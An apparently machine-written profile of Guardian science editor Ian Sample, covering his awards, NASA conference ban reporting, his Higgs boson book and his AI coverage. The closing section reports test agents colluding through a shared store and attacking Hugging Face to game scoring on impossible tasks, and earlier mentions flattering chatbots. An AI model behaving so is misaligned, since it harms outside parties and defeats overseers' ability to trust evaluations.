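# Ian Sample: Guardian science editor and science journalist

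## From a doctorate in biomedical materials to science editor

Ian Sample is a British science journalist, the science editor of the Guardian and a presenter of its podcast Science Weekly. He joined the newspaper in 2003 and has covered physics, medicine, space, animal behaviour and artificial intelligence. He wrote *Massive*, a book on the search for the Higgs boson, the particle associated with the field that gives elementary particles mass. The Association of British Science Writers has given him at least six awards, including British Science Journalist of the Year in 2023.

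Sample came to journalism from research. He has a PhD in biomedical materials from Queen Mary, University of London, according to *Ian Sample*, his author page at National Observer, a Canadian news site that carries some of his stories. Biomedical materials are the metals, ceramics and polymers that surgeons and dentists put into the body, and researchers in the field study how they wear and how living tissue reacts to them. His publishers, Penguin and Hachette Book Group, use the looser label "biomedical science" in *Ian Sample*.

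Before he became a reporter, Sample edited journals at the Institute of Physics, the British learned society for physicists. Handling manuscripts and referees' reports is a good way to learn how scientific claims get published. He then wrote features for the weekly magazine New Scientist before moving to the Guardian.

Both publishers also say that the Association of British Science Writers named him investigative journalist of the year in 2005, but the association's *Award Winners 1966-2023* lists neither Sample nor an investigative category for that year. It does list him under 2004, when he and Rob Evans won "best journalism on a science subject" for "Wired Awake", a Guardian story of 29 July 2004 about Provigil, a drug that can keep pilots and combat troops awake for days.

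This is almost certainly the award the publishers mean. In those years the association listed its prizes by year of publication. One 2005 winner was published on 31 December 2005, so that prize can't have been presented before 2006. By the same reckoning, Sample and Evans would have received theirs in 2005. The word "investigative" may come from the prize's old name, since the 2003 list has "best investigative journalism on a science subject" and the 2004 list has "best journalism".

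He won again for 2006, in a category for writing on healthcare bioscience, with a story about a tobacco farm in Kent that might supply a life-saving drug. In 2013 he shared the ABSW's news prize for his report on the discovery of the Higgs boson, and he won it outright in 2014 and 2015. Nobody else on the ABSW list has won the news prize two years in a row.

Of the 2014 and 2015 winners, one is about who may attend a scientific meeting and the other is about laboratory safety. Neither reports a discovery. Science journalists have not always wanted that kind of work. Andy Extance, chair of the Association of British Science Writers, recalls in its *75th Anniversary Brochure* (2022) that editors once wanted writers who would criticise scientists when necessary, and that the early science journalists fought them over it.

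### The NASA conference ban

Astronomers studying the hundreds of planets that the Kepler space telescope had detected around other stars planned to meet at NASA's Ames Research Center in California from 4 to 8 November 2013. In late September the organisers turned away six Chinese scientists who had registered. Sample reported the refusals, and that American astronomers were staying away in protest, in "US scientists boycott Nasa conference over China ban", published on 4 October (the ABSW lists it under the 5th, presumably the print date).

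Sample's article quoted the refusal that Mark Messersmith, who worked on the Kepler project, emailed to Chinese applicants. The congressman Frank Wolf later quoted that passage to NASA in *Wolf Letter to NASA's Bolden Correcting Record on Restrictions Involving Chinese Nationals*. *Wolf Shirks Responsibility for Effects of China Ban* (Kulacki, 2013) reproduces NASA's explanation to the applicants that federal law "forbids us from hosting any citizens of the People's Republic of China" and that the same rule covered Chinese scientists already working at other American institutions.

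The other evidence came from people willing to speak on the record. PBS NewsHour's *Boycott planned over Chinese nationals banned from NASA conference* (2013), which credited the Guardian with the story, repeated remarks from two of them. Geoff Marcy, an astronomer at the University of California, Berkeley, had told the paper that it was "completely unethical" to shut countries out of pure science, and said he would not go. Alan Boss called the ban politics rather than science. Boss is the more valuable witness because he was one of the meeting's organisers and confirmed the exclusion from the inside.

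Four days after publication, Wolf objected. He chaired the House subcommittee that oversees NASA's funding and had written the restriction. In a letter to NASA's administrator, Charles Bolden, he called both the article and the guidance from Ames "riddled with inaccuracies".

Two separate rules had been confused. Wolf's clause, which Congress passed in 2011, stops NASA from spending money on bilateral cooperation with China or Chinese-owned companies, and from hosting official Chinese visitors. It does not mention private individuals. The other rule was Bolden's. After a possible security breach by a Chinese citizen at a NASA site in Virginia, he told Congress on 20 March 2013 that he had stopped granting new access to nationals of certain countries. AFP's *NASA ban on Chinese scientists 'inaccurate'* (2013) lists eight of them, including China, Burma and Uzbekistan. That order covered individuals,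 but it was temporary, and Wolf understood that NASA had already lifted it.

According to Physics Today's *NASA will let banned Chinese scientists reapply for conference* (2013), officials had apparently refused the six because of the temporary policy and then cited the 2011 clause in their letters.

So Sample reported the ban correctly but misdescribed the law. *Astronomers Dump on NASA About China When Congress Is To Blame* (Cowing, 2013) quoted his article's claim that a law passed in March prohibited anyone from China from setting foot in a NASA building. The clause contained no such prohibition. The same passage also wrongly identified Wolf as chair of the whole appropriations committee.

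I think most readers would say this should count somewhat against the story, because the clause is short and public, and anyone who read it beside the email could have seen that the two were inconsistent.

But the mistake began at NASA, whose staff had put it in writing. A government shutdown had sent 97 percent of the agency's employees home on 1 October, and AFP tried several times that week to reach its press officers but got no answer.

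Others misread the clause even though they had its text. PBS NewsHour printed it in full, under a sentence saying that it kept Chinese nationals out. Keith Cowing, who runs the website NASA Watch and cited the section by number, was certain that any Chinese participation was "utterly illegal". He therefore argued against the boycott, saying that NASA had no choice, that only the Kepler mission would suffer, and that astronomers who disliked the law should have taken it up with Congress. His reading of the law turned out to be wrong, although he was right that the trouble had started in Congress.

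The correction undid the ban. Boss told AFP that NASA officials had noticed Wolf's statement and were trying to fix the problem despite the shutdown. In an email to Wolf on 10 October, *Text of Bolden Response to Wolf Letter Re Chinese Participation* (Bolden, 2013), Bolden called the refusals unfortunate and attributed them to mid-level managers at Ames. He wrote that these managers had acted without consulting headquarters, in a passage that AFP's *NASA vows to review ban on Chinese astronomers* (2013) also quotes. He added that the scientists could reapply once the government reopened.

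Physics Today's *Ban on US–China space program ties means missed opportunities for NASA* reports that a NASA spokesman later spoke of "extreme caution" and that the six received new invitations. The boycott then ended, and Marcy went back on the list. Debra Fischer of Yale University, who had threatened to withdraw her team over the refusal of her postdoctoral researcher, Ji Wang, said "I'm so happy" in Physics World's *Astronomers call off boycott of NASA conference*.

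There is fairly good evidence that Sample's article influenced NASA, which is often not the case when newspapers claim such results. Wolf wrote to Bolden because he had read the article, and Bolden gave way two days later. The article was not the only pressure on NASA, because the astronomers had begun their protest before Sample wrote about it and the organisers were looking for a way round the ban.

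The law did not change. Gregory Kulacki, who worked on East Asia for the Union of Concerned Scientists, argued that Wolf was blaming NASA for a fear that Wolf himself had created. Kulacki pointed out that under American export rules, even a casual conversation with a Chinese colleague at a conference could count as passing on controlled technology, so a cautious manager would naturally refuse. This is a persuasive explanation of why the Ames staff read a narrow clause so broadly.

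Later events support Kulacki's view. According to AIP's *The Week of Sept. 15, 2025* (2025), NASA reportedly barred Chinese nationals from working on its programmes in September 2025, even those with US visas. Congress renewed the restriction in January 2026, according to Northwestern University's *NASA Compliance Updates*. Wolf's distinction between a Chinese citizen and the Chinese state, which got six scientists into a conference in 2013, now protects fewer people.

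### Laboratory safety and the editor's post

"Revealed: 100 safety breaches at UK labs handling potentially deadly diseases", the story that won in 2015, appeared on 4 December 2014. The ABSW judged it as news and gave that year's investigative prize to Alexander Masters for "A Plutocratic Proposal", in the Wellcome Trust's magazine Mosaic.

Sample was apparently still a science correspondent when he wrote about NASA, since the association gave him that title in its 2014 list. He therefore became science editor no earlier than October 2013. Tim Radford, an earlier science editor, spent 32 years at the Guardian and was also its letters, arts and literary editor at various times, according to Edge's *Tim Radford*. The ABSW's 2004 list includes both Sample's prize for the Provigil story and a lifetime achievement award for Radford, who had recently retired.

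Sample still reports as well as edits. The stories under his name at National Observer cover Italian researchers who found plastic particles in the fatty plaques of patients with arterial disease, crows and magpies that build nests out of anti-bird spikes, a record for energy from nuclear fusion, and a study of thirsty plants that give off up to 50 popping sounds an hour. This range is ordinary for a newspaper science reporter, who has a new paper to understand and explain each time.

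Sample's 2023 award was for British Science Journalist of the Year, a title that first appears in the ABSW's list in 2019. He was the first Guardian journalist to win under that title. The ABSW names the winning articles for its news and feature prizes but names none for this award, which suggests that the judges looked at a body of work. They had done so the year before, when they chose Clive Cookson of the Financial Times for a "selection of pieces", according to the Medical Journalists' Association.

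### Science Weekly

Sample spends a good part of his working week on Science Weekly, the Guardian's science podcast, and shares the presenting with Madeleine Finlay. Ivy.fm's *Podcast appearances and mentions of ian sample*, which runs to August 2025, lists 311 episodes across 20 podcasts that feature or mention him. Most of the recent ones are from Science Weekly, which in 2025 usually came out on Tuesdays and Thursdays and ran for 13 to 23 minutes.

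Many episodes are a single interview. On 25 March 2025, Sample talked to Nick Turk-Browne, a psychologist at Yale, about why people cannot remember their early childhood. Turk-Browne had new research on whether infants fail to form memories or adults fail to retrieve them. When the subject is in the news, the guest may be a colleague. After a power failure blacked out most of Spain and Portugal that spring, Sample asked the Guardian's energy correspondent, Jillian Ambrose, whether renewable energy was to blame, as some people claimed.

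In other episodes, Finlay interviews Sample as the reporter who knows the story. One such episode, on 13 February 2025, covered "mirror life", hypothetical microbes built from mirror-image versions of the molecules that living things use. A group of scientists had called for a halt to the research because of the danger to life on Earth. Sample explained why the idea had first excited people and what might go wrong. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had worked towards mirror cells, then described what made her change her mind.

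In another, looser format, two journalists discuss three of the week's stories. On 8 May 2025 Sample and the science correspondent Hannah Devlin discussed an international study of human flourishing that placed Britain third from bottom, an advance in reading the charred scrolls from Herculaneum, and a man who had let snakes bite him more than 200 times in the hope of finding a universal antivenom.

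## Massive and the search for the Higgs boson

Most of Sample's work is short, but *Massive*, published in 2010, is a book of about 300 pages on a single particle, the Higgs boson, which nobody had yet found. Reviewers mostly liked it, but some of the physicists among them had complaints that take a little physics to understand.

The Higgs field fills all of space, and the more strongly a particle interacts with it, the heavier the particle is. Photons, the particles of light, have no mass because they don't interact with the field. According to Kirkus Reviews' (2010) summary of the book, everything in the universe existed as energy until the field switched on an instant after the Big Bang. However, the field does not explain most of the mass of everyday things. The quarks inside a proton supply only about 1 percent of its mass, according to the New York Journal of Books review of *Massive*,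 and the rest comes from the force that binds them.

Theorists wanted such a field because of the weak force, which causes some kinds of radioactive decay. It acts only over tiny distances, so the particles that carry it, the W and Z bosons, ought to be heavy. But the equations for the force have a symmetry, and writing masses into them by hand spoils it. Theorists got around this by leaving the equations alone and letting empty space break the symmetry. In his Physics Today review, *Massive*, Michael Peskin (2011) compares space on this view to a magnet. The laws that govern the atoms in a magnet favour no direction, but the atoms still line up and one end becomes north.

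Six theorists, in three groups, published the idea in 1964. Robert Brout and François Englert published first. Peter Higgs of the University of Edinburgh came next, after one journal rejected his paper, and Gerald Guralnik, Carl Hagen and Tom Kibble followed. Higgs was the first to identify a particle with the field, which is why the particle has his name. In *Massive*, a post on his physics blog, Peter Woit (2010) would give the main credit to Philip Anderson, a solid-state physicist who described the mechanism in 1963. Guralnik's group knew of Anderson's paper but did not cite it. Guralnik later argued that Anderson had only suggested that the mechanism was possible, without the analysis to support it.

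Finding the particle took almost 50 years, partly because nobody knew how powerful a machine they needed. *Search for the Standard Model Higgs Boson at LEP* (2003) explains that the theory does not fix the particle's mass. The paper covers one of the main searches, which used the Large Electron–Positron Collider (LEP) at CERN. LEP ran from 1989 to 2000 and reached 209 GeV. (The GeV is a unit of energy also used for mass, and a proton's mass is a little under 1 GeV.) LEP would mostly have made a Higgs boson together with a Z boson, which takes 91 GeV, so it could not make a Higgs much heavier than about 115 GeV. The Higgs boson's mass is about 126 GeV. Congress cancelled a larger American machine, the Superconducting Super Collider, in 1993. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) started up in 2008 and broke down nine days later.

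### The book and its editions

Virgin Books published the British edition as *Massive: The Hunt for the God Particle*. The American edition, subtitled *The Missing Particle That Sparked the Greatest Hunt in Science*, followed from Basic Books on 2 November 2010. In a review on a popular science blog, Brian Clegg noticed that Sample was "rather snooty" about the term "God particle" while using it on his cover.

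Both publishers of *Massive* released revised paperbacks after the discovery. Basic Books dates the American edition 8 January 2013, and Penguin dates the British one, now subtitled *The Higgs Boson and the Greatest Hunt in Science*, 1 February. The reviews discussed here are of the first edition, which ends with the search still under way.

Sample's best material came from Higgs. Marissa Cevallos wrote in *Book Review*, for Science News, that Higgs was retired, did not use email and answered the telephone only when he was expecting a call. Woit knew of no earlier writer who had persuaded Higgs to tell his story in detail. The book opens in 1966 with Higgs on his way to Princeton to explain his theory to the physicist Freeman Dyson, and it returns to his life throughout.

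Sample arranges a long series of scenes around him. The aging Werner Heisenberg harshly attacks Guralnik's version of the idea at a meeting in Germany. In a bar at Heathrow, two physicists study a photograph that is evidence for the Z boson. Carlo Rubbia races a second CERN team to the W boson, misdirects his rivals and publishes first. An operator in the LEP control room dismantles part of the machine and holds the pieces to ransom. Sample also spends a chapter on fears that a collider might destroy the Earth or the universe.

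Sample's account of the Superconducting Super Collider includes causes of its failure that were unrelated to physics. Physics World's *Weighty matters* (2010) mentions two of them. President George H. W. Bush fell ill at a banquet in Japan, which dampened efforts to bring in Japanese partners, and Arab–Israeli peace talks later pushed a campaign to save the project out of the news.

The Royal Society shortlisted *Massive* for its 2011 science book prize. The book was on the longlist of 13 that the Royal Society (2011) announced in June. It was among the six finalists in September, when the judges called it "a real page-turner", according to *News & Views item* (2011). Tushna Commissariat (2011), in *Prize-winning science book makes waves*, confirms the shortlist and reports that Gavin Pretor-Pinney won with *The Wavewatcher's Companion*.

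### The reviews

The anonymous physicist who reviewed *Massive* (2010) for CERN Courier knew many of the people in the book and said it conveyed their voices "without the distortions that one often observes" in press reports. The reviewer also praised Sample for crediting all the theorists who contributed. Peskin had doubted that Higgs should be a major character, since Higgs's fame rests on one paper, but he too found the treatment fair.

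Chad Orzel (2011), in *Massive by Ian Sample*, seemed to disagree. He counted only three paragraphs on what the other five theorists thought about the particle's name, though some of them were plainly annoyed. These judgements are compatible, because Sample says who did what but says little about the quarrel that followed. That is odd for a book marketed on rivalry.

Reviewers disagreed about the book's treatment of the physics. Physics World liked the analogies and saw no oversimplification, while Clegg suspected that Sample didn't really understand the material. CERN Courier thought Sample had deliberately kept the physics thin, and found one error. Sample wrote that a heavy Higgs boson should show up as four leptons (electrons or their heavier relatives, muons), but for a light one he mentioned only decay into two photons, which makes it sound like the usual outcome.

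A Higgs boson in fact very rarely decays to two photons. The LEP physicists calculated that a Higgs boson of 115 GeV would decay to a pair of bottom quarks 74 percent of the time. The rates in *Observation of a New Particle in the Search for the Standard Model* (2012), the discovery paper from the LHC's ATLAS experiment, imply that only about 0.2 percent decay to two photons. Physicists look for photon pairs anyway because proton collisions produce far fewer of them than bottom quarks by other routes. CERN Courier thought the error would bother only purists, which seems right for a general reader. The neat split between heavy and light did not hold in 2012, though, because the particle turned out to be light and four-lepton events were a large part of the evidence.

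Peskin's complaints about the experimental history are more serious. He wrote that the book leaves out nearly all the work of the electron accelerators, including the discovery of quarks, and the political and technical struggles over the LHC itself. He worked at SLAC, an electron accelerator laboratory in California, so he had a stake in the first omission, but it is still a large one. He also thought the chapter on the Superconducting Super Collider was unsatisfactory, and Orzel found it one-sided, as if Sample had spoken only to particle physicists. Clegg, however, thought the race between the colliders was the best part of the book.

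### Why one collision proves nothing

Peskin objected most to Sample describing discoveries as single events, such as the photograph at Heathrow or a LEP detector that "flickered in a way that it had never done before". The ATLAS results show what is wrong with describing discoveries this way.

A Higgs boson decays almost at once, and the detector records only what it turns into, which is sometimes four leptons. Other processes occasionally produce four leptons too, and a given set looks much the same whatever produced it. ATLAS physicists counted the sets with a combined mass between 120 and 130 GeV. They found 13, having expected about 4.9 without a Higgs boson and another 5.3 with one.

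Nobody can say which of the 13 came from Higgs bosons. Based on the expected numbers, each had a nearly even chance of being background, so only the total counts as evidence. If the true average is 4.9, the standard formula for random counts predicts a count of 13 or more about once in 600 tries.

The background is enormous for photon pairs. ATLAS recorded 59,039 pairs between 100 and 160 GeV and expected about 190 of them to come from Higgs bosons. A random count typically differs from its average by about its square root, here 243, so the 190 would be undetectable if they were spread over the whole range. But they cluster around the mass of the Higgs boson, in a hump about 4 GeV wide. If the background is treated as level, a strip of that width would hold roughly 3,900 ordinary pairs, give or take 62, plus about 140 from Higgs bosons. Physicists call the typical deviation sigma, so this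 hump would be a little over two sigma high.

More data makes a real signal stand out. Four times as many collisions would make the hump four times as big but the typical deviation only twice as big, so a two-sigma excess would become four sigma. A fluke tends to shrink as data accumulates. ATLAS had an excess of 2.9 sigma in its 2011 data, and CMS, the other large LHC experiment looking for the Higgs boson, had one of 3.1 sigma. By the summer of 2012, ATLAS had more data and had combined several kinds of decay, and its excess had reached 5.9 sigma.

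Particle physicists usually wait for five sigma before they use the word "discovery". At that threshold, the probability that background alone would produce an excess at least as large is about 1 in 3.5 million, according to *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013). This is not the probability that the particle doesn't exist. Louis Lyons (2014), in *Statistical Issues in Searches for New Physics*, warns against confusing the two. Most professional basketball players are tall, for example, but a tall person is very unlikely to be a professional basketball player.

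The five-sigma threshold is so strict because physicists look in so many places. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) quotes the physicist Arthur Rosenfeld's estimate that his field produced at least 100,000 potential bumps a year. At three sigma, chance alone would make about 135 of those look like particles each year. At five sigma, it would produce one false particle about every 35 years. The threshold is still a convention, and *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* suggests that one nearer three sigma might be enough if physicists allowed properly for all the places they had looked. Past experience supports caution, however. After the Higgs discovery, ATLAS and CMS both saw a bump near 750 GeV, at 3.9 and 3.4 sigma, and *Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) records that it disappeared with more data.

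LEP's apparent Higgs signal was one of the bumps in the data that went away. *Search for the Standard Model Higgs Boson at LEP* (2001), a provisional analysis, put the chance of a background fluke at 3.4 percent. The final version in 2003 raised it to 9 percent. It listed 17 best candidates, compared with 15.8 expected from background alone and about 24 if there had been a Higgs boson of 115 GeV. For the most striking collision, the expected signal from a particle of that mass was nearly five times the expected background. That collision was almost certainly background too, because the real Higgs boson was too heavy for LEP to make. Peskin could not have known this when he wrote his review, but it strengthens his objection.

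A single event is good evidence when almost nothing else could have produced it, so the Heathrow scene is partly defensible. But LEP did not meet that condition, and the LHC, where Peskin expected signals at a trillionth of the rate of ordinary collisions, is even further from meeting it.

The book's focus on single events surely comes from telling the story through people, since a scene needs a moment when somebody sees something, and nobody sees an excess build up over two years. The light treatment of the physics has the same cause. But one more clause would have fixed the mistake about photons, and the missing struggles over the LHC had plenty of people in them. Orzel wanted more of the personal quarrels, and Stephen Curry (2010), in *Light work of a heavy matter*, enjoyed the book's speed but wished that Sample had stayed longer with Rubbia and his rivals. Some of the faults therefore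 come from pace and selection. Peskin had nothing against heroes, and hoped that later books would find them among the young physicists who worked out how to pick such rare signals from the background.

### The discovery report

The Higgs boson discovery came on 4 July 2012, though New York Journal of Books had told its readers not to expect it before 2015. The Guardian published Sample's report the same day under the headline "Higgs boson: it's unofficial! Cern scientists discover missing particle".

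"Unofficial" was a good word for it, because a five-sigma result more or less rules out a background fluke but doesn't identify what made the bump. In the ATLAS paper, which followed later that month, physicists reported "a new particle" in the title and described it as compatible with the Standard Model Higgs boson. They still had to measure how it behaved.

The Association of British Science Writers gave the report its judges' award for news at a ceremony in London on 20 June 2013 (IOP Publishing, 2013). Sample shared the award with Geoff Brumfiel of Nature, who had written about radiation doses from the Fukushima nuclear accident. Nick Collins of the Telegraph was a runner-up for a story saying that the skeleton under a car park would prove to be Richard III.

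## Reporting on artificial intelligence

Universities, campaigners and other outlets have documented some of Sample's stories about artificial intelligence, and most of these report a warning from experts or a demand for new rules. Stories about AI rarely come with an agreed test like the one particle physicists use for a discovery, which they had passed when Sample reported on their work in 2012. Readers can judge the AI stories only by looking at the experts' reasons and at what happened later.

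These stories are a small and accidental selection from more than twenty years of work, so they cannot show how often Sample has written about AI. The outlets that picked up two of them, on a watchdog for AI and on a possible "Hindenburg-style disaster", credit the Guardian without naming a reporter.

### Decisions nobody can explain

In *Computer Says No*, a feature of 5 November, Sample (2017) wrote about the problem of making AI systems fair, accountable and transparent, which he called "one of the most crucial areas of AI research". He reported that the AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, had called on public agencies to stop using black-box systems, whose decisions nobody can explain to the people they affect. Kate Crawford, one of the institute's founders, told him that systems in high-stakes fields had to be accountable to the public.

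A good example of the problem is a lawsuit in Houston, Texas, that had ended less than four weeks earlier. In 2011 the city's school district licensed software from the SAS Institute to measure how well its teachers taught. According to Courthouse News, the software compared the test results of a teacher's students with the statewide average for the same grade or course. Education Week (2017) reports that for five school years these "value-added" scores made up a significant part of each teacher's evaluation, and that the district could dismiss teachers based on that evaluation. SAS owned the formula, and neither the teachers nor the district could see how it produced a score or check that the score was right.

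One of the plaintiffs, Daniel Santos, was an award-winning sixth-grade teacher whom the software had rated ineffective, according to the American Federation of Teachers. He and several colleagues sued with their union in 2014. They relied on the Fourteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, which stops a state from taking someone's property without due process. A public school teacher's job can count as property, and the teachers argued that they could not defend their jobs against a score they could not check.

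In *Houston Federation of Teachers, Local 2415 v. Houston Independent School District*, magistrate judge Stephen Smith (2017) saw nothing wrong in principle with measuring employees' performance, and he thought it understandable that a company would keep its algorithm secret. But this secrecy conflicted with the teachers' right to due process, and in May 2017 he ruled that they had a viable claim. The ruling was a real change because, as Amrein-Beardsley points out, federal courts had previously upheld dismissals based on such scores.

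The district settled in October. According to the union's announcement, reprinted in *Good News VAM Is Dead in Houston* (Ravitch, 2017), the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test or challenge. The union expected this to end the practice, because no contractor was willing or able to meet that condition.

Houston's software was a black box because a company kept it secret, which a court can address. Many AI systems are hard to explain even when everyone can read their code, because their behaviour depends on millions of numbers adjusted during training. Crawford's answer works for these systems too. In AI Now Institute's *AI Experts Want to End Black Box Algorithms in Government*, she says that agencies can disclose how a system performs without publishing its code, and that citizens should be able to find out how it was tested.

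The ban recommended in the AI Now Institute's *AI Now 2017 Report* (2017) therefore also covered ready-made AI models that nobody had reviewed or validated. Sample's one-sentence summary gave only the lack of explanations as the reason for the ban. That is a fair simplification for a newspaper, but it omits the practical point that a hospital can let outsiders test software it cannot explain.

### The call for a watchdog

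On 27 January 2017, The Guardian's *AI watchdog needed to regulate automated decision-making, say experts* reported a proposal for a body to protect people from discrimination by automated systems. The experts were a team from the University of Oxford and the Alan Turing Institute in London, according to ITPro's *Calls for watchdog to prevent AI discrimination*. Their argument is mostly about European law.

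The European Union approved its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016, to take effect in 2018. Researchers, officials and journalists said it would give people a right to an explanation of any decision a computer made about them. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi examined the text in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* and concluded that the regulation would not give people that right.

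They first asked what an explanation would contain. Before anyone applies for a loan, a bank that scores applicants by computer can describe the system in general terms, such as what kinds of data it uses and what the score is for. After scoring an applicant, the bank can also say which facts about her counted and how heavily. She needs this second explanation if she wants to contest a refusal.

The GDPR mentions a right to an explanation of an individual decision only in Recital 71, which is in the non-binding preamble. The European Parliament had wanted the right in the binding text, but the Council, which represents the member states, had preferred a recital. Wachter and colleagues inferred that the legislators had left it out of the binding articles on purpose. Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved", but Wachter and colleagues read this as a right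 to a general description of that logic.

Article 22 restricts automated decisions, but only those "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. A company might escape it by having an employee nominally approve each decision. Houston's teachers would also have struggled to use it, because the score was only one part of their evaluation.

The watchdog is the seventh of the paper's eight recommendations. Wachter and colleagues expected companies to resist explaining their systems for fear of revealing trade secrets, so they proposed that a trusted third party examine the systems in confidence, including the reasons for particular decisions. Existing data protection authorities could do this, or the EU could create a regulator to audit algorithms before or after companies start using them. The Guardian led with the watchdog rather than the legal finding,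 which seems sensible for a general reader.

Other lawyers disagreed with the finding. In *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, Selbst and Powles (2017) accepted that no single provision is called a "right to explanation", but denied that the right was "illusory", since Articles 13 to 15 already promise people meaningful information. The law firm Bristows pointed out in *AI ethics and trust* that Britain's Data Protection Act 1998 already let people ask how a computer had made decisions about their work or credit, but that they had seldom asked. If anything, this favours a watchdog, because an auditor does not have to wait for a complaint.

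Later in 2017 the British government announced a data ethics centre, but because the centre was advisory, it was not what the Oxford team had asked for. AlgorithmWatch's *United Kingdom* lists transparency among the centre's six proposed themes.

The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the legal argument in February 2025, in Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that Article 15 entitles people to an explanation of how a system used their data to reach a particular result. If a company claims that this would reveal trade secrets, it must show the material to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. So Selbst and Powles were closer on the law, but the court's solution for trade secrets looks a lot like the trusted third party that Wachter and colleagues wanted. Britain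 has moved the other way with its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which allows more decisions by software alone, provided that people can contest them and ask for a human to step in.

### Autonomous weapons

Eight days after the feature on black-box systems, Sample reported that scientists were calling for a ban on "killer robots". According to the summary in James Madison University's *Ban on killer robots urgently needed, say scientists* (2017), weapons with explosives and target recognition were within reach and could strike without deferring to a human controller.

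The occasion was *Slaughterbots*, a short film that the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, had released the day before with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. In the film, palm-sized drones use facial recognition to find people and kill them with small explosive charges. Russell appears at the end and says that the film only combines technologies that already exist.

Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, thought the scenario unrealistic. That December, he wrote that armies were already working on ways to jam and shoot down small drones, and that even chicken wire would stop the ones in the film. He added that a treaty would not prevent terrorists from building crude versions. Russell and three co-authors replied that these weapons are dangerous because of their scale. A weapon that needs no operator can be launched in any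 number, so a small group could kill as many people as a large army. Chicken wire would do little against such an attack, since it can protect a building but not everyone in a city.

In April 2018 a Swiss government centre supported one part of the film when it fired a three-gram charge at a model of a head and concluded that a victim would be very unlikely to survive. But The Economist had noted in December 2017 that nobody had yet achieved the level of coordination between drones shown in the film.

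In July 2018, *Thousands of scientists pledge not to help build killer AI robots* (Sample, 2018) covered the campaign's next step, a pledge not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's announcement, *AI Companies, Researchers, Engineers, Scientists, Entrepreneurs, and Others Sign Pledge* (Conn, 2018), reported that 2,400 individuals from 90 countries and more than 160 companies and organisations had signed.

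The Guardian's headline called the signatories "thousands of scientists", which was generous. The announcement's title also includes entrepreneurs and "others", and the line under the headline named the chief executive of SpaceX. More importantly, a pledge binds only the people who sign it, and those who want to build such weapons have no reason to sign. The campaigners released a second film in 2021 and were still asking the United Nations for a ban.

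### The Hindenburg warning

In February 2026 the Guardian reported a warning from Michael Wooldridge, a professor of AI at Oxford, that technology firms were under so much pressure to release new products that they risked a disaster that would destroy confidence in AI. Landymore describes much of what Wooldridge told the paper in *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, an article for the technology site Futurism.

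The Hindenburg, a German airship filled with hydrogen, caught fire in front of film cameras while landing in New Jersey in 1937. Wooldridge said that airships were "a dead technology from that point on". He used the comparison to argue that companies are selling a promising technology they have not tested enough, and that one spectacular failure could turn the public against all of it.

Landymore mentions two of Wooldridge's scenarios. One is a deadly software update for self-driving cars, which is worrying because an update can reach a whole fleet before anyone notices the fault. In the other, a major company collapses after an AI system makes a bad decision.

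Wooldridge also worried about the chatbots that millions of people already use. They are built on large language models, AI systems trained to predict text, which he called "glorified spreadsheets". He disliked how companies make chatbots seem human. He would prefer something like the computer in Star Trek, which in an early episode answers a question by saying it has insufficient data.

Two experiments published soon afterwards support him on this. In the first, described in the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher retrained five AI models to sound warmer and compared each with its original. The warm versions made significantly more factual errors and agreed more often with users' false beliefs. In the second, according to Stanford University (2026), chatbots giving personal advice affirmed what users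 had done even when it was harmful or illegal. Users came away less empathetic and more convinced that they were right, and they still preferred the agreeable chatbots. That preference gives companies a commercial reason to keep the flattery, the kind of pressure Wooldridge had in mind.

Wooldridge's lecture at the Royal Society on 18 February was calmer in tone. It was titled "This is not the AI we were promised", according to the Royal Society's *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture* (2026). Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026) says he told the audience it was not a critique of AI and called current systems "quite marvellously weird".

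In the lecture he contrasted large language models, which mainly match patterns in vast amounts of data, with what he called "algorithmic intelligence", in which a computer works out a precise and reliable answer to a well-defined problem. A spreadsheet is a very good example of this, unlike a language model. Calling chatbots "glorified spreadsheets" makes sense as a reminder that they are not people, but it is a poor description of how they work or go wrong.

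### The attack on Hugging Face

Something like the failure Wooldridge feared happened within five months. In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the reports that OpenAI and outside investigators published on 26 August.

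*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is the outside report, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, AI models that carry out long tasks by themselves, on a test of hacking skill. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but they all fetched software from the same internal store, and about 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages there.

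Many of these agents then looked for a way to get a passing mark on tasks they could not do. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the automatic scoring worked. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and took part anyway.

This fits Wooldridge's first claim well. The technology was powerful, its makers had not understood what it would do, and the weak point was an ordinary piece of engineering that nobody had designed to keep users apart. It is less clear whether commercial haste was to blame, because the agents were in an evaluation, not a product on sale, and the METR investigators did not examine how OpenAI came to run the evaluation that way.

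The incident is harder to reconcile with the view that AI systems are "tools and nothing more than that". One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of their work. Some risked failing their own task to run experiments whose results would help the group. Wooldridge would not find this outlandish, since the Royal Academy of Engineering names him as a founder of the study of how AI systems interact. But the failure took hundreds of agents and several days, so an airship with one fatal flaw is a poor comparison.

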